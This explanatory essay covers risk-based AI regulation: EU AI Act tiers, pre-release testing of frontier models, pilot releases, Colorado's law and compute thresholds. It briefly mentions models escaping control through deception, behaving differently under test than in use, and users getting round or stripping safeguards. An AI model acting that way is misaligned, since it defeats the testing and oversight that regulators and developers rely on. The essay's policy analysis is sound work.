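# Risk-based AI regulation and mandatory testing of frontier models before release

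## What are risk-based rules, frontier models and pilot tests?

Risk-based regulation of artificial intelligence makes rules stricter when the harm they guard against is more likely or more severe. The alternative is a blanket rule that applies the same requirement to all AI systems, whatever their use or danger. The European Union took the risk-based approach in its AI Act, which became law in 2024. Much of the debate now concerns the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier models, and whether governments should require developers to test them before release.

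### Risk, and the rules that follow from it

The legal scholar Ebers writes in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that risk generally means the likelihood that a hazard will cause harm. The AI Act's definition, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, also includes severity, combining it with the probability of harm. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them.

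In an invented example, a spam filter wrongly hides one message in a hundred, and the user loses five minutes to each mistake, or an average of three seconds per message. A hospital triage tool, which decides which patients a doctor sees first, badly misjudges one patient in ten thousand, and one in ten of those patients dies as a result. The triage tool errs a hundred times less often than the filter, but ten of every million patients die because of its errors.

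The EU AI Act treats spam filters and emergency triage tools very differently. It has four risk tiers, with outright bans at the top. According to *Risk levels*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, spam filters remain largely unregulated, while a high-risk system needs a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the law's requirements. The Act's list of high-risk uses, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes emergency patient triage. A single rule for both would, depending on its strictness, either make the spam filter's maker pay for paperwork that protects nobody or let the triage tool go into use unchecked.

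Multiplying likelihood by severity requires numbers, which are sometimes unavailable. Spam filters make mistakes often enough for people to count them. Nobody has a comparable record of AI models helping people build biological weapons, so the likelihood has to be guessed, and because the harm would be so large, a small change in the guess greatly changes the estimated risk. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, a scholarly article on the Act's logic, therefore proposes fitting requirements to the uncertainty of a risk as well as its severity.

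### Acting before harm or after it

Some rules apply before anyone gets hurt. A government can require tests, or it can go further and ban sales until a regulator has cleared the product, which is called approval regulation. Other rules apply afterwards. Courts can require the maker to pay for the damage (liability), or an authority can order the product off the market (recall). Many industries are subject to both kinds of rules.

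*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper by 24 authors from AI companies, universities and think tanks, makes the same distinction. It contrasts fines, which punish companies after they break safety rules, with licences, which work in advance, as they do in air travel, drug manufacturing and banking.

Acting after harm occurs has the advantage that the regulator doesn't have to predict anything. But it works only if someone can trace the harm to its source, the responsible company can pay for it, and the product can be recalled. The head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, told the Doha Forum on December 5, 2026 that "Released models cannot be recalled," as reported by Constantin (2026) in *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines*. This is fully true only of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download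 and keep. A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off, as Anthropic did in June 2026 with two of its best models after a US export-control order, Fortune (2026) reported. But switching a model off does not undo harm already done with it. In *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI asks for federal testing partly for this reason, to prevent harm instead of relying mainly on accountability afterwards.

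### What a frontier model is, and where a regulator could look

Anderljung and colleagues define frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. A foundation model is a model trained on broad data that can be adapted to many tasks. Their examples of dangerous capabilities include enabling a non-expert to make a biological or chemical weapon and escaping human control through deception.

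The word "could" in the definition matters because rules that covered only models already known to be dangerous would not require anyone to look for danger in the others. The definition leaves out narrow systems, even harmful ones. Researchers once set a drug-discovery program to search for toxic molecules, and it produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. Anderljung and colleagues would leave such programs to more targeted laws, since the programs' developers can foresee the harm. They also concede that their definition is too loose for a statute. Legislators have used proxies instead, mainly training compute (the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model) and the size of the developer.

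A developer starts building a frontier model by assembling a huge collection of text and computer code. At this stage, a regulator could ask what the developer included and what it removed.

Next comes training, in which the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) and software adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that later predictions improve. A run can take several months. Developers commonly save a copy partway through to check progress, and Anderljung and colleagues suggest that governments might require risk assessments at that stage too. A dangerous ability may appear before the run ends, and a thief can steal an unreleased model, so a regulator might also inspect the company's security long before release.

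Developers then add safeguards. They train the model further to make it more likely to refuse dangerous requests, add filters that catch some of what gets through, and limit who may use the model. Testers check these safeguards by red teaming, which means deliberately searching for ways to make the model misbehave.

A company's own staff often use a model before its release. Anderljung and colleagues point out that this internal deployment blurs the line between development and release. A rule that applies only from release onward would not cover it.

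A developer can release a model as a chatbot, through a connection that lets other companies' software send it requests, or by publishing its weights. The model's capabilities may keep growing after release. Customers fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own data, and connect it to search engines and other tools. Users also find better ways to prompt it. For example, telling a model to reason step by step significantly improved its performance. A test result therefore goes out of date even if the weights never change. The white paper suggests repeating a lighter version of the risk assessment regularly, for example every three months, as well as before any large update.

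### Laboratory tests and pilots

A laboratory test takes place before the public can use the model. Testers put questions to it, set it tasks in a simulated environment, or try to break its safeguards, and no customer depends on the outcome. Two government bodies run such tests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department, evaluates leading companies' models before release under voluntary agreements. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), studies the risks of advanced AI and tests models for them.

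Testers can do things in a laboratory that would be reckless in public. When NIST (2026) announced new testing agreements in May, it said that developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. Testers can then find out what a model is able to do, including tasks that its safeguards would block for an ordinary customer.

A pilot is a limited, monitored release to selected users or settings, which the developer widens in stages as results come in. Pilots are useful because a general-purpose model has too many possible uses for any team to test in a laboratory, and users will try things the team did not think of. Anderljung and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that "you have to deploy it to a million people" before discovering some of what a model can do. They also cite a user who found, years after the first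 release of OpenAI's GPT-3, that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction. Models can also behave differently in testing and in use, and more laboratory testing might not reveal the difference.

A laboratory test of the hospital triage tool might run it on old patient records and compare its rankings with what later happened to the patients. A pilot might put it in one emergency department for a month, with a nurse checking each decision. The pilot exposes real patients to the tool's mistakes, so it makes sense only after the laboratory test has gone well.

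A limited release makes sense only if the developer can end it. In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMa model to researchers who applied for them. Within a week, users had posted the weights on several websites, so Meta could no longer limit the release.

Restricting access to a model becomes a pilot only when someone records how the first users fare and uses the results to decide whether others get access. Access can also be restricted for other reasons. When OpenAI kept its best model from general release in June 2026, the government limited access, according to Fortune, to keep the model's capabilities from criminals and hostile states.

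### From the EU's proposal to the calls for compulsory testing

The EU proposed its AI Act on April 21, 2021, according to the *EU AI Act* entry in AGORA, an archive of AI laws. Like many proposals of its time, it focused on the setting in which people use an AI system. ChatGPT, which came out later, was not tied to a particular setting. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts that in 2023 EU legislators scrambled to adapt the draft to generative models, and OpenAI openly argued for licensing the most powerful ones.

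*Frontier AI Regulation*, published the same year, explained why rules for particular uses would leave a gap. A rule for hospitals, for example, does nothing about a criminal who uses the same model at home. The paper gave three reasons. First, dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly, because some skills improve suddenly as models grow, though the paper acknowledged that researchers dispute how real this effect is. Second, developers cannot reliably stop a released model from causing harm, because users keep finding ways around the safeguards. Third, capabilities spread quickly, through open release, imitation or theft, to people regulators cannot reach.

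The paper recommended that governments set up a process for writing safety standards, obtain more information from developers, and have some means of making them comply. It also proposed an initial set of standards. Developers would assess each model for dangerous capabilities and for controllability, meaning how reliably it does what its user or developer intends. Outside experts would also examine the model, and developers would keep watching for new information after release. Developers would judge danger by how much the model adds to what people could already do without it, so repeating an easily found recipe would count for little.

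The remaining standard links the assessment to the release decision, and it is risk-based regulation in miniature. The white paper illustrates it with imaginary systems:

| What the assessment finds | Example | What happens to the model |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers elementary-school biology questions | No extra restrictions from frontier rules |
| No severe risk found, but notable uncertainty | An assistant that digests scientific literature as well as a person but has no new insights | Careful monitoring, perhaps for 12 months, and limits on passing the weights to high-risk parties |
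| Severe risk in some uses, safety in others | An assistant that helps create vaccines but could also predict pathogens that escape them | Release with identity checks on customers, limits on fine-tuning and strict monitoring |
| Severe risk that safeguards cannot reliably contain | An assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture | No release; the developer secures the model and considers deleting it |

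The white paper cites a survey in which 98 percent of 51 experts agreed that leading AI laboratories should assess risks before deployment. The sample is small, and agreeing that companies should do this is different from agreeing that the law should require it. The paper is cautious about legal requirements. It says that the models of 2023 did not appear to have such dangerous capabilities, and that licensing them might burden developers out of proportion to the danger. It also warns that regulation can entrench established companies, which is worth remembering because several of the paper's authors worked for such companies.

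Models had these capabilities by 2026. In April Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems on its own. The model fits the third row of the table well, since defenders can fix the vulnerabilities it finds and attackers can exploit them. The White House considered a government review before release, according to CSIS, but its June executive order created only a voluntary scheme.

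That same month, two of the leading developers asked for more. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposed requiring the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release, though CAISI would have no power to block them. This was a weaker demand than the licensing OpenAI had favoured three years earlier. Anthropic (2026) proposed compulsory testing for biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three, and set out ways a government might stop an unsafe release.

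A regulator has to know roughly what risk a system poses before it can fit a rule to that risk. For a spam filter or a triage tool, the intended use reveals most of the risk. A frontier model has no fixed use and may have abilities its developers did not expect, so someone has to test it before anyone can tell which rules should apply to it.

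## Why fit AI rules to particular risks and uses?

The argument for fitting rules to particular risks and uses is older than AI regulation. It developed in the regulation of waste sites, food hygiene and banks, where officials have always had too few inspectors to check all premises.

### Too many visits to the pet cemetery

In 2004 the British government asked Philip Hampton to find ways to make inspections cheaper for businesses without weakening protection. In *Reducing administrative burdens*, Hampton (2005) counted more than three million inspections a year and concluded that many went to the wrong places. For example, officials inspected one pet cemetery eight times a year because it was classed as a waste site.

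Trading standards officers, who check whether shops and pubs give fair measure, were a clearer example. In one year they checked 22 percent of alcohol measures and found 2 percent of them wrong. They checked only 10 percent of traders' weights, though 6 percent of those were inaccurate. Hampton calculated that checking 20 percent of the weights and 5 percent of the alcohol measures would have meant a quarter of a million fewer inspections, while doubling the checks on weights, where errors were more common. His report recommended that every regulator choose its visits by assessing risk, and that no inspection take place without a reason.

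After the Environment Agency began scoring waste sites by risk, its inspections fell by a third, from 125,000 a year to 84,000. The agency saved on inspections, but these figures don't measure pollution, so they don't show whether the environment stayed as well protected.

In *Really responsive risk-based regulation*, the legal scholars Black and Baldwin (2010) explain that officials have always had to choose which rules to enforce and where, because no regulator can enforce every rule in every firm all the time. A risk-based regulator makes these choices openly. It decides which harms it exists to prevent and how much risk it will tolerate, then estimates how likely each firm is to cause those harms and how bad they would be. It uses these estimates to score the firms and sends inspectors according to the scores. A score usually combines the danger of a firm's business with the quality of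 its management, so a well-run chemical plant may score lower than a badly run one.

Exempting low-risk firms from regulation helps small firms most. Hampton cites a survey in which businesses with two employees spent more than six hours a month per employee on government regulation and paperwork, compared with two hours in businesses with more than 50 employees. A blanket rule for AI would probably also burden small firms more, because the cost of preparing compliance documents depends little on how many customers a company has.

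Fitting rules to particular uses can also draw on regulators' existing expertise. An official who has spent years on industrial machines knows how they injure people, and an AI office would have to learn it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, takes this approach to machinery. It moves AI in machines out of most of the Act and into the existing machinery law, and requires the European Commission to add equivalent AI requirements to that law by August 2028. But relying on specialist regulators can leave one business answering to many of them. Hampton found farms answering to more than 20 inspectorates, and wanted to merge 31 national regulators into seven.

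### How to spend 120 inspections

An invented example shows how much targeting can matter. A regulator oversees 1,200 AI systems and has the budget for 120 inspections a year. One shop chatbot in ten has a fault that will do £1,000 of harm that year, so the expected harm is £100 per chatbot. One hiring tool in ten has a fault that will do £50,000 of harm, or £5,000 per tool on average. One hospital triage tool in 20 has a fault that will do £2 million of harm, or £100,000 per tool on average. Suppose an inspector always finds the fault and the company always fixes it.

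| System | Number in use | Expected harm per system | Even spread: inspections | Even spread: harm avoided | By expected harm: inspections | By expected harm: harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop chatbots | 1,000 | £100 | 100 | £10,000 | 0 | £0 |
| Hiring tools | 150 | £5,000 | 15 | £75,000 | 70 | £350,000 |
| Triage tools | 50 | £100,000 | 5 | £500,000 | 50 | £5,000,000 |
| Total | 1,200 | | 120 | £585,000 | 120 | £5,350,000 |

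With the same budget, the targeted plan avoids about nine times as much harm as the even plan. The even plan checks a tenth of every group, so 100 of its 120 visits go to chatbots.

The example assumes that every inspection costs the same and works equally well. Black and Baldwin drop that assumption in an example with two imaginary companies. Scatterco presents 90 units of risk and Millco 80. But Scatterco is disorganised and spread over many sites, so £5,000 of enforcement reduces its risk by 20 units, while the same money reduces Millco's by 60. A regulator that always targets the biggest risk would choose Scatterco and achieve a third of the risk reduction possible at Millco. It should spend its money where each pound prevents the most harm. If one triage inspection in the table took as long as 30 inspections of hiring tools, the regulator should inspect the hiring tools first, because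 those 30 inspections would avoid £150,000 of harm and the triage inspection £100,000.

Black and Baldwin add that regulators often cannot make this calculation. It works for common accidents at well-known firms, but much less well for rare events, where nobody knows how much risk an inspection would remove.

### From precision regulation to four tiers

Ryan Hagemann and Jean-Marc Leclerc of IBM offered an early version of this reasoning for AI when they called for "precision regulation". Under their proposal, a company would first make a quick assessment of each system's intended use, how much it does without a person, and how heavily the user relies on its answers. A high-risk use would then need a detailed assessment that outsiders could audit, while a low-risk one might need only a cursory look. Companies would test for bias before deployment and again during use. Duties would also depend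 on control, so a business that trained and ran its own system would have more of them than one that only supplied tools.

IBM reported that 62 percent of Americans and 70 percent of Europeans preferred precision regulation of technology, while under 10 percent in either place supported broad regulation. The survey is weak evidence because few people would choose "broad" over "precise" and IBM sells AI to businesses. IBM also wanted bias testing to follow agreed standards, without new AI-specific requirements. The EU similarly sorted AI by use but attached legal duties.

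| Tier in the AI Act | Example | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Social scoring, or emotion recognition at work | A ban |
| High risk | Software that helps choose job applicants or decide who gets a loan | Risk management, checks on data, technical documentation, record-keeping, testing and human supervision |
| Limited risk | A chatbot or a generator of deepfakes | Telling people that they are dealing with a machine, and labelling certain generated content |
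| Minimal risk | A video game or spam filter | Nothing under the Act |

Most of the examples come from the Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* page. The European Commission says the vast majority of AI systems in the EU are in the bottom tier. Separate rules apply to general-purpose models.

The European Commission's *Article 6* page sets out two ways an AI system can fall into the high-risk tier. The system may be a product that already needs an outside safety check under EU law, as many medical devices do, or a safety component of such a product. Or its use may be listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers areas such as hiring, education, credit and law enforcement.

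The high-risk duties were due to start on August 2, 2026 for the uses on the list and a year later for AI in regulated products. The amending regulation postponed the first date to December 2, 2027 and the second to August 2, 2028. The stated reason was that the technical standards for companies were late and the national supervisory authorities had not been set up on time. Even after those dates, a company may keep selling a hiring tool that was already lawfully on the market, without meeting the new duties, until it significantly changes the tool's design.

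The rest of the Act kept to its timetable. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the existing bans still apply and that most of the transparency duties began in August 2026. The EU also added bans on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. These start on December 2, 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. So by December 2026 the EU was enforcing the Act's strictest tier and one of its lightest, but the tier with most of the testing and paperwork was still at least a year away.

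### Systems in the wrong tier

A tiered scheme depends on sorting cases into the right tiers, and regulators have sorted badly before. Hampton visited a small local authority that was responsible for safety at one of the largest industrial installations in southern England, because the site was classed as a warehouse and only factories went to the national inspectorate. The inspectorate's role there stopped at the railway platform where supplies arrived.

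Under the AI Act, companies do much of the risk classification themselves. A provider whose system appears on the high-risk list can declare that it is not high-risk, as the law firm Freshfields explains. The system must pose no significant risk and meet one of four conditions, for example that it performs only a narrow procedural task or improves work that a person has already finished. Software that sorts job applications into folders by date would probably qualify, but software that ranks the applicants would not. Software that summarises each application in three lines is harder to classify. It might be clerical help or might determine who gets an interview, depending on how many recruiters read any further, and the provider has a financial reason to call it clerical.

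The Act addresses this in several ways. A system that profiles people is always high-risk if its use is on the list. A provider claiming the exemption must write down its reasoning before it sells the system, register the system in an EU database, and show the reasoning to the authorities on request. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, the Commission's draft guidelines also prevent a provider from escaping the high-risk tier with a disclaimer or a narrow description if customers are realistically going to use the system for a high-risk purpose.

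These answers are reasonable, but they rely on someone reading the files. The guidelines were legally due on February 2, 2026, but DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* dates the draft to May 19. Since the high-risk duties do not apply yet, nobody knows how often providers will misjudge their systems or how often the authorities will notice. Experience elsewhere suggests that official judgements can be wrong too. Black and Baldwin report that some regulators reviewed their own risk scores and found that supervisors had overrated firms' internal controls by about 30 percent.

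Systems can also be placed in too high a risk category. The Act's original definition of a "safety component" was so loose that AI inside a regulated product might have counted as high-risk even if it only saved energy or made the product more convenient. The 2026 amendments narrowed the definition to parts that are meant to prevent danger or whose failure would endanger health, safety or property. The correction took two years, and companies preparing under the old wording presumably bore some of the cost.

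### Rights, and harms that add up

The table of inspections gives the cost of a faulty hiring tool in pounds. Many people would object that some wrongs should not be included in such a calculation. If a hiring tool marks down women, the hours it saves the employer do not make up for it, even if few women lose out.

One reply is that a system's risk can determine how closely officials examine it without changing what it is allowed to do. Discrimination in hiring is illegal whatever the software's risk tier. The tier determines how much the provider must check and document beforehand. IBM took the same position, saying that unlawfully biased outcomes "should never be considered acceptable".

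The EU also bans some uses outright, but even a ban can require a judgement of degree. The new rule on sexual images forbids any system built to make them without consent. General image generators are a harder case, because users may be able to make such images with them against the developer's wishes. The law forbids a general generator only if that result is foreseeable and reproducible and the developer lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, so somebody has to decide how well the safeguards must work. I don't think any wording could have avoided that judgement without banning image generators altogether.

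Another criticism is that a regulator focused on large risks will neglect small ones that add up. Black and Baldwin (2012), in *When risk-based regulation aims low*, observe that low-risk firms and activities tend to make up most of what a regulator oversees. Suppose the invented regulator had 100,000 shop chatbots instead of 1,000. Their total expected harm would be £10 million, twice that of the triage tools. But each visit to a chatbot would still prevent only £100 of harm, so the visits would still be a poor use of inspectors' time.

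In that case, a rule for the whole group helps if it is cheap to follow. One example is the duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine, since a company can comply with one line of text and anyone can check that it has. The objection still holds for harms that no cheap rule would prevent.

Errors in the risk scores themselves are more troubling. British regulators used risk-based supervision before the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009. Black and Baldwin recount that packaging loans into securities concentrated risk and tied banks together, while regulators, who looked mainly at individual banks, believed it spread the risk. Black and Baldwin call the general problem "model myopia", in which officials become attached to the risks already in their scoring system and stop looking for others. They also blame political pressure to regulate lightly, so the scoring method was only part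 of the failure.

Hampton had recommended a small number of random inspections as a check on the scores. In the invented example, if the regulator moves ten visits from hiring tools to randomly chosen chatbots, it gives up £50,000 of avoided harm and gains £1,000, a net loss of less than 1 percent of what the targeted plan achieves. In return, it might discover that chatbots are more dangerous than it thought. Black and Baldwin warn that this works only if inspectors put the usual scoring form aside during those visits, since otherwise they will look for the same risks as before.

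### Nobody has said how much risk is acceptable

The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to reduce its risks until what remains "is judged to be acceptable", according to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, but the Act sets no numerical threshold. Two careful companies could therefore disagree about whether a triage tool that misjudges one patient in ten thousand is acceptable.

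Fraser and Bello y Villarino, in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, called the Commission's original draft of this rule unworkable. They wanted a standard of reasonableness that took costs and benefits into account, with guidance from regulators and a say for the people affected. The final text is softer in some respects. For instance, providers must design risks out only "in as far as technically feasible". But the text still doesn't define "acceptable".

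Black and Baldwin argue that how much risk to accept is a political question that no scoring method can answer. They also describe why officials avoid answering it in public. Voters expect protection from everything, so a regulator that announces which failures it will tolerate is in trouble when one of them happens. Regulators therefore tend to make the choice within the scoring system, by setting a threshold that few outsiders ever see.

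A blanket rule does not solve this problem, because it also leaves some risk, and the people who write such rules rarely say how much. But a risk-based law is presented as a closer match between rules and danger, so it is fair to expect that of it. A legislature could at least set a maximum error rate for a few well-understood uses. Statistical certification requires such a limit, because it works by comparing a system's measured failure rate with it.

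### What happened in Colorado

Colorado passed a risk-based AI law in 2024 but repealed it before it took effect. The Colorado AI Act covered high-risk systems, those that play a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. Developers and the businesses using their systems would have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The law also called for annual impact assessments, risk-management programs, and reports to the state attorney general when a system discriminated, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

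Critics said these duties would stifle innovation. Two years of delays and failed amendments followed, according to National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026). Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the law in federal court, and the Trump administration issued an executive order against state AI laws. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that the attorney general then said he would not enforce the old law while a new one was pending. The governor signed the replacement on May 14, 2026, only weeks before the original law's start date of June 30, as Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset* (2026) notes.

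The new law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. It drops the duty of care and the annual assessments. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026), companies must instead tell people when they use an automated tool for an important decision, explain a decision that goes against someone, let that person correct wrong data, and offer meaningful human review. The attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation.

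Colorado's new law still fits rules to uses, covering loans and hiring but not spam filters. However, it drops most of the work that companies would have had to do before anyone was harmed. A rejected applicant can now find out why and ask for a person to review the decision, but that helps only applicants who suspect a problem and pursue it. It would do little for a patient whom a triage tool had placed too far down the queue.

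The rewrite also left it difficult to decide which tools the law should cover. The new law covers tools that "materially influence" a decision, and the EU's exemption uses nearly the same words. Software clearly influences the outcome when a recruiter reads only the top 20 of 500 applications it ranked, but its influence is much less clear when the recruiter reads all 500 after seeing the ranking. Deferring to sector regulators proved awkward too. Holland & Knight (2026) list new accommodations for health-care bodies, insurers, lenders, schools and medical devices, while Consumer Finance Monitor notes that the rewrite removed earlier conditional exemptions for some federally regulated companies, which brought many more companies under the law.

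Colorado repealed its 2024 Act before it applied to anyone, so the repeal doesn't show whether the Act would have reduced discrimination. It is better evidence of how hard such laws are to put into practice. A legislature has to define the risky uses, settle the exemptions and explain what counts as enough care, and companies can contest each of those choices before the first inspection. The EU had a similar problem when its standards were late, and gave itself more time. Colorado postponed its law once and eventually dropped the hardest parts.

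## How can risk-based rules cover a model with no fixed use?

Colorado's legislators could list the decisions that worried them, such as hiring and lending, but nobody can write such a list for a general-purpose model. The same model can draft a letter to a landlord, explain algebra to a child and find a flaw in a bank's software, and its developer sells all these abilities as one product.

A legislature can regulate each use of the model, the model itself, or the company that builds it. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) compares the three approaches and favours regulating the company.

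### Rules for the use

The case for regulating uses is that harm often depends on what someone does with a model's answer. *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) gives the example of phishing emails, which trick people into opening a malicious link or attachment. The email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open a file. The harmful part is the file, which the model never receives. To stop the model from writing such emails, a developer would have to stop it from writing ordinary work emails too.

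Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that, with a few exceptions, nobody can judge whether a model is safe without knowing where and how people will use it. They would put most defences outside the model, for example in email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses. Regulating uses also leaves developers free to experiment, and it lets regulators set strict rules for hiring and none for homework, even if people use the same model for both.

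The main weakness is that some dangers arise before anyone uses the model. A tendency to deceive people, for example, would probably develop during training, and Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that customers would have little ability to detect it. Customers might even be deceived themselves. Legislators would also have to foresee a product's important uses when its makers keep discovering new ones.

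Use-based rules can also apply very broadly. HB 1709, a Texas bill under consideration until March 2025, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affected people's access to jobs, loans and other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that when a company advertises a job on social media, an algorithm decides who sees the ad. On their reading, the company might have needed an impact assessment just to post the ad.

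Cullen O'Keefe replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), arguing that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the setting, so a blanket statement either way is unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor had already allowed exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used.

The phishing example also involves an ability that is common and mostly harmless. A fraudster could write a polite email without AI, but few attackers could find thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities without it. Anthropic's Mythos found thousands in 2026. Context still determines whether a defender or an attacker uses that ability, but the damage an attacker can do depends heavily on the model.

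Narayanan and Kapoor want red teams to test models for early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do, and they want outsiders to lead the work. A developer that showed its own model could carry out a cyberattack would have to admit this when releasing it, so it has a reason not to find out. Their argument is a good reason to distrust a certificate declaring a model safe, but a much weaker reason not to measure what the model can do.

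### Rules for the model

Regulating the model puts the burden on a handful of developers rather than on their millions of customers. One test before release can also inform every later use. The difficulty is deciding which models to cover without naming them, because the law has to apply to models that do not exist yet.

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, such as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. The legislature added the cost condition because computing gets cheaper, so a threshold based only on operations would eventually cover ordinary models.

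Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. According to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law*, he agreed with the bill's goals but wanted a solution informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He also objected that the bill singled out models by size, regardless of the setting they were used in, and might create a false sense of security about smaller models.

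The EU set its threshold ten times lower. Under the AI Act, the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include a formula for estimating the compute of many large language models:

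training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Predicting the token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four.

Suppose a developer trains two models on 15 trillion tokens each:

| Parameters | Calculation | Training compute | Above 10^25? |
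|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) | 9 × 10^24 | No |
| 200 billion | 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) | 1.8 × 10^25 | Yes |

With this much data, a model crosses the EU threshold at about 111 billion parameters and would need about 1.1 trillion to reach 10^26. A model does not suddenly become dangerous at 111 billion parameters, and the compute estimate is imprecise. The Commission accepts an error of 30 percent, so the smaller model's true total could be 1.17 × 10^25, which is over the threshold.

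The formula is meant for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. A developer can instead estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they run, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieve. With the Commission's figures for Nvidia's H100, 10,000 of these chips running at half their top speed would pass 10^25 operations in just over 23 days.

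Compute is a useful measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when it has to reserve the chips. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. It can then argue that the model is not among the most advanced, but it can't avoid the classification by citing its safeguards. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it.

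### Why compute is a fading proxy

Laws often use proxies, and a rough one can still be useful. But Ball and Ramakrishnan observe that no research finding identifies 10^26 operations as the point where catastrophe becomes likely, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the choice of that number rather arbitrary. Proposals for international agreements differ even more. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists four that would prohibit training above a fixed amount of compute, with limits from 10^24 to 10^27.

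A more serious problem appeared in the month of Newsom's veto, when OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason before answering. It did better on many tasks when it had more computing power and time to answer. This computing, called inference, does not count towards a training threshold. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan think SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini.

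*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) uses illustrative figures to show how large the gap could be. A capability that takes 10^26 training operations when a model answers in one pass might take only 10^24 if the model reasons for longer or produces many answers and picks among them. That model would be below both the EU and California thresholds. The reduction in training surely varies by task.

Developers can also use distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The Commission does not count the compute used to train the larger model, so the small one can inherit some of its abilities and stay below the threshold. Fine-tuning raises a similar problem. Freshfields explains that the EU treats a company that modifies someone else's model as its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 200-billion-parameter model,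 that would be 6 × 10^24 operations, but removing a model's safeguards can take far less.

A fixed threshold also covers more and more models as training runs grow. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the compute used for frontier models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, an ordinary frontier model would cross a threshold set ten times above today's largest training run in about 20 months. A regulator could end up covering many large, unremarkable models while missing a smaller, more dangerous one.

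Which compute counts toward a model's total is also open to dispute. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should include the compute used to generate artificial training data or to repeat a run that failed halfway. The Commission answered some of these questions less than two weeks after their paper came out. If a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100, but it need not count the compute for failed experiments whose results it throws away. California's current definition includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but does not mention artificial data, so the same model might have different totals under EU and California rules. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, regulators have no independent way to check the totals and rely on what developers report.

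### Rules for the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid much of this by regulating large developers. Their sample law covers any company that spent more than $1 billion developing general-purpose AI in the previous year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American companies are at the frontier, and expect that group to change more slowly than the models it produces.

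Their best argument is that many risks do not come from any single model. A spy could steal a company's secret training method, or an employee could sabotage its safety systems. A company might also own a highly capable agent without dangerous knowledge of biology and a weaker model with it, and the two could be more dangerous together than either alone.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks. A bank's product can quickly become risky if the bank gets careless, while a drug that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous through its maker's carelessness. So American law mostly regulates drugs one by one, but many of its rules for banks depend on the institution.

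Regulating the company also avoids having to define a "new model". Developers constantly fine-tune, combine and update their models, so requiring a full report after every small change would be unworkable. A company could instead report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities it had found, and report separately before a decision that might seriously increase risk.

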